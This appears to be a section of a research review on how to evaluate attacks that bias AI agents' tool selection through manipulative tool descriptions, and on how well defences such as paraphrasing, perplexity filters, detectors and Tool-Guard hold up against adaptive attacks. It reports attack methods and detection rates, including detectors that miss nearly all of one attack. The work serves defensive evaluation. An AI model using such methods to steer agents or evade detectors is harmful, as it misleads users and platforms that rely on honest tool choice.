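ToolTweak also accessed DeepSeek through the model developer's service. If the developer updated the model partway through a self-attack, different rounds would use different weights, and the highest score might come from whichever version was easier to influence. Evaluators can guard against this by using open weights or a dated version. They can also retest the original description after the last round, because a large change in its selection rate would suggest that the model had changed.

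### What a report should contain

A report should name the attacker, feedback and victim models, even when all three are the same, and give their versions, settings and run dates. The settings should include the system prompt, because Blankenstein and colleagues found that rewording it changed which tools a model favoured.

The final score should come from queries that neither the attacker nor the search has used, and the original description should be tested on the same queries. The report should also include a fixed baseline, a persuasive text that every victim receives unchanged. Several such texts would be better than one, given how differently o4-mini responded to two of them.

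At least one outside attacker should be better than the victim at writing tool descriptions that succeed, which evaluators can check on a few other victims. It should get the same feedback from the victim and the same number of rounds as in the self-attack. GPT-OSS, Gemini and DeepSeek, whose descriptions transferred best in ToolTweak, would have been reasonable outside attackers for Llama and Qwen. A Llama score that stayed near 34% against all three would be far better evidence of robustness than its self-attack score.

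Researchers should also publish each individual choice, with the query, the order of the tools and the round. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that without such records, a misleading comparison often can't be corrected afterwards. They had to run new experiments for their own case study.

The main figure reported for each victim should be the highest score that any attack achieved against it. In ToolTweak, taking the higher of the self-attack and fixed-sentence scores raises the average over the six models from 55.8% to 67.2% and moves Grok from third to first.

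The choice of attack also changes the ranking of newer models. Of the four models that Dai and colleagues used only as victims, Qwen3-32B is the most vulnerable to the importance tag on TSABench, but GPT-5 is the most vulnerable to TSA, the strongest attack on all four.

Taking the maximum score across attacks brings back some of the inflation from picking the best round. Evaluators should therefore choose the strongest attack on one set of queries and report its score on another. They should also run the same number of attacks on every victim, because the highest of five scores will tend to exceed the highest of two even if the victims are equally robust.

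## Testing defences when one model plays several roles

A defence can add a fourth model to a test, a defender that rewrites or inspects the tool descriptions before the agent chooses among them. If the same model also writes the attack, the result depends partly on how that model treats its own text. The result also means little if the attacker could not adapt to the defence, so researchers use an adaptive attack, which they optimise against the defended system.

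Zhan and colleagues broke eight defences against instructions hidden in the content an agent reads, using adaptive attacks that succeeded more than half the time. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) cites this work and therefore doesn't treat a low success rate for a fixed attack as evidence of robustness.

### Paraphrasing by the agent's own model

The main defence in ToolTweak is paraphrasing, in which the victim model rewrites every tool's description before choosing a tool. The same model is therefore attacker, feedback model, defender and victim. Sneh and colleagues instruct it to remove opinions from the descriptions, keep all the essential information and add nothing new. Tool names and parameter schemas stay the same.

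The experiment measured the selection rate in three conditions. In the first, a model attacks an undefended agent that runs on the same model. In the second, the agent paraphrases the winning description from that attack before choosing a tool. In the third, the adaptive condition, the attacker runs a new search against an agent that paraphrases descriptions throughout.

| Model in every role | No defence | Defence, old description | Defence, new description | Gain from adapting, in points |
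|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 81.6% | 48.6% | 59.7% | 11.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 73.6% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 4.6 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 50.7% | 32.7% | 44.8% | 12.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 48.7% | 30.1% | 37.5% | 7.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.9% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 12.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0% | 27.2% | 34.4% | 7.2 |
| Average | 55.8% | 39.4% | 48.5% | 9.1 |

The attack raised the average selection rate by about 36 points over the unattacked baseline. Paraphrasing removed 45% of that gain when the attacker kept the old description, but only 20% when the attacker adapted. On Qwen and Llama, the adaptive attack did as well against the defence as the original attack did without it.

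The old descriptions were already partly prepared for the paraphrasing defence, because the attacker's instructions asked for text whose bias would survive rewording. The 9-point gain therefore comes from rerunning the search with feedback from the defended agent. An attacker whose instructions hadn't mentioned rewording might gain more by adapting.

However, some of the 9 points may be luck. The adaptive score is the best of ten rounds, while the score for the old description under the defence presumably comes from a single run. At a true rate of 40%, picking the best round could raise the score by up to about 7.5 points. Testing both descriptions on new queries would remove this advantage.

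Sneh and colleagues also checked whether paraphrasing made the agent use the five tools more evenly. It did for 88% of the attacked tools on DeepSeek and 60% on Qwen, but only 42% on Llama. They point out that the attack had less effect on Llama, which left less bias to remove.

### Whether a model spares its own cues

Paraphrasing worked much better against the four fixed sentences of praise. It cut their selection rate from 68.7% to 30.2% on DeepSeek, and from 65.0% to 27.5% on average across the six models. The average drop removed 83% of the gain, so an evaluator who tested only the fixed sentences would have thought the defence nearly solved the problem.

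In a smaller test on pairs of equivalent tools, agents called the tool with added praise up to about 6.5 times as often as the original. After paraphrasing, they called it slightly less often than the original.

ToolTweak's text may have survived paraphrasing better because the same model wrote and paraphrased it. When deciding what is essential, the model may favour the kinds of claims it would have included itself. This would be a form of self-preference that affects what the model keeps when editing rather than what it chooses.

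Other differences could also explain the result. The fixed sentences are separate from the rest of the description, so a paraphraser can delete them without changing anything else. Any gain from ToolTweak's new tool names would survive paraphrasing, whichever model did it.

The results for the fixed sentences do rule out one simple version of the idea, that a model can't remove a cue that influences it. Grok chose tools with the fixed sentences 89.5% of the time, but only 22.7% after paraphrasing the sentences itself. GPT-OSS kept the largest share of the attack's gain both for its own descriptions (81%) and for the fixed sentences (32%), so it may just remove less when it paraphrases, whoever wrote the text.

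Sneh and colleagues didn't test a different paraphraser. In *A2M*, a separate study from MCP-ITP, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar defence against another attack on tool selection. It reduced the average rate at which agents called the malicious tool from 80.7% to 72.5%. That is about half the drop in ToolTweak, but A2M counts a call at any point in a run, whereas ToolTweak counts only the first. This suggests that paraphrasing can be a weak defence against other attacks too. Testing whether models preserve their own cues when paraphrasing would require comparing different paraphrasers on the same descriptions.

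Two models would be enough for such a test. Each writes descriptions, both models paraphrase all of them, and a third model chooses among the tools. If $P_{ij}$ is the selection rate when model $i$ writes and model $j$ paraphrases, the advantage of being paraphrased by one's own writer is

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(P_{11} - P_{12}) - (P_{21} - P_{22})\big]$$

Differences in how well the models write and how strictly they paraphrase cancel out, as in the four-cell estimate of the self-attack advantage. A positive $c$ would mean that the models tend to leave their own cues in when they paraphrase. The tools should keep their original names in all four cells. With existing descriptions of 50 tools and 100 queries per tool, the test would take 20,000 agent calls, less than half as many as one model's self-attacks.

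### Predictability filters

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model predicts unusually poorly. A model usually predicts its own writing well, so if DeepSeek scored descriptions it had written, the scores would partly reflect which model wrote them. Sneh and colleagues avoided this by using GPT-2, which wasn't one of the models they attacked. They also chose it because it is small and takes little compute to run.

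Sneh and colleagues found no useful perplexity threshold, because the attack descriptions were on average no harder for GPT-2 to predict than the originals. Blocking text for being too predictable would penalise ordinary writing. The attack descriptions were much longer, though, and length and perplexity together mostly separated them from the originals. Sneh and colleagues suggest that a simple classifier could use both, but warn that stronger versions would amount to detecting AI-written text. Such a classifier would probably also flag honest providers who use a model to write their documentation.

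Perplexity is more useful against text that a search has edited token by token. *From Allies to Adversaries* (2024) used Llama 3 to measure the perplexity of malicious tools aimed at a retriever. The mean was 267.17 when the attacker had access to the retriever's internals. Without that access, it was 16.35, close to the scores of ordinary tools.

Shi and colleagues found a smaller difference in their ToolHijacker tests. On MetaTool, a filter that measures perplexity in short stretches of text missed 85.71% of the gradient-free descriptions and 57.14% of the gradient-based ones. These rates match 6/7 and 4/7, which suggests a small sample, so the difference may be due to only a few descriptions.

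*SEAL* (2026) set the filter's threshold to flag 5% of benign instructions, but the filter still missed a large majority of the attacks. Known-answer detection, which tests whether a text stops a model from following an instruction with a known answer, failed in every scenario. It had also missed every malicious ToolHijacker description.

### Detectors built on other models

Dai and colleagues tested five detectors on finished attack descriptions. Three combine keyword rules with model-based checks, and the other two prompt a model to judge the text. The rates below are the share of descriptions that each detector flagged on TSABench.

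| Detector | Importance tag | ToolHijacker | TSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Scanner | 100% | 2.12% | 0% |
| MCP-Shield | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| MCP-Guard | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GAPMA-D | 4.25% | 8.51% | 4.25% |
| LLM Detector | 90.1% | 85.3% | 0% |

The highest detection rate for TSA was 4.25%, or two of 47 descriptions. On MetaTool, the highest was 6.36%, from MCP-Guard. Dai and colleagues didn't optimise TSA against any of these detectors, so the detectors failed even without an adaptive attack. ToolHijacker's search didn't use LLM Detector's verdicts either, so the 85.3% detection rate on ToolHijacker is weaker evidence for the detector than it appears.

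A detector also has to let ordinary descriptions through, which the rates above don't measure because they cover only attacks. Dai and colleagues excluded a sixth detector, PromptLocate, because it flagged every benign description. It looks for instructions aimed at an agent, and ordinary tool descriptions also contain instruction-like text. Its detection rate on attacks alone could have made it look excellent.

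Twenty people also ranked sets of six descriptions from most to least suspicious. People can't share a model's blind spots as a copy of the attacker might. TSA's average rank was 4.00, almost the same as the benign description's 4.03, while the participants found ToolHijacker's descriptions and the importance tag significantly more suspicious. With only 20 participants, the test could have missed a small difference between TSA and the benign description. But the participants were looking for suspicious text, so ordinary users would probably notice less.

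### Tool-Guard and its adaptive tests

*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes Tool-Guard, a defence against hidden instructions that make an agent misuse other tools. It does not target descriptions that bias a choice between tools.

Tool-Guard keeps tools in two lists and has the agent plan separately with each, so a description in one list can't affect choices in the other. All tools start in one list. Before a call runs, a model checks whether the tool fits the user's task and whether the call's arguments come from the request or earlier results. If either check fails, Tool-Guard moves the tool to the other list and the agent plans again.

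On 97 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, Tool-Guard cut the attack success rate from 43.30% to 2.06% on GPT-4o and from 52.58% to zero on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attack succeeds when the agent takes the attacker's harmful action. With no attack, GPT-4o completed 72.16% of the tasks with the defence and 76.29% without it.

The researchers also tested adaptive attacks, but only on GPT-4o-mini. They used the jailbreaking methods PAIR and TAP to revise the poisoned descriptions against Tool-Guard's checks. They then tried three handwritten variants, none of which succeeded against the defence. The variants were slightly weaker than the original attack even without the defence, so they did not make the test harder.

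| Attack on GPT-4o-mini | Without Tool-Guard | With Tool-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.31% | 0% |
| PAIR | 15.45% | 2.06% |
| TAP | 13.40% | 0% |

These results are encouraging, but GPT-4o-mini was one of the hardest models in the study to attack. Without the defence, PAIR succeeded on only 15 of the 97 tasks, which left little room to show how well Tool-Guard works. Even zero successes in 97 independent tasks would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 3%. An adaptive test on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash would be much harder to pass. Shi, Wang and colleagues say they ran all the attacks using GPT-4o-mini, so it may also have written them. A stronger attacker model might have done better.

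Tool-Guard probably wouldn't stop ToolTweak. Tool-Guard's relevance check uses the tool's own description and rejects only completely unrelated tools. A weather tool with an exaggerated description is still relevant to a question about the weather. The low success rates are therefore weak evidence about biased choices between equivalent tools.

### The hardest test and the most realistic one

The hardest test of a defence gives the attacker feedback from the whole defended system, including any paraphraser or detector. Evaluators should run the search with several attacker models and report the highest attack score, measured on new queries. One attacker should be the victim's own model, because that model might leave in cues it wrote itself if it also does the paraphrasing. But using one model in every role isn't automatically the hardest test, since a model that writes weak attacks would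 make the defence look stronger than it is.

Each defence needs its own search for attacks. In *APEX* (2026), a study of a defence against hidden instructions, the researchers optimise each attack against one defence. They use separate models, with GPT-5.4 writing the attacks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the target. Running such a search for ToolTweak's 50 tools would take 50,000 agent calls for each combination of victim, attacker model and defence.

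The most realistic test depends on what the provider can see. ToolTweak's provider receives usage statistics from the live platform, which already include the effects of any defence the platform runs. The provider would adapt to paraphrasing even without knowing about it, so the 48.5% average is a better guide to this threat than the 39.4%. In a realistic test, the provider could still choose any attacker model, and the paraphraser would be whichever model the platform uses. That could be a cheap model that rewrites each description once, when a provider submits it.

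An outsider without usage statistics would have to optimise the tool description on a stand-in model and publish the result, perhaps after guessing which defence the platform uses. Sneh and colleagues tested transfer and paraphrasing separately, so we don't know how well a description tuned on one model would work if a second model paraphrased it and a third chose among the tools.
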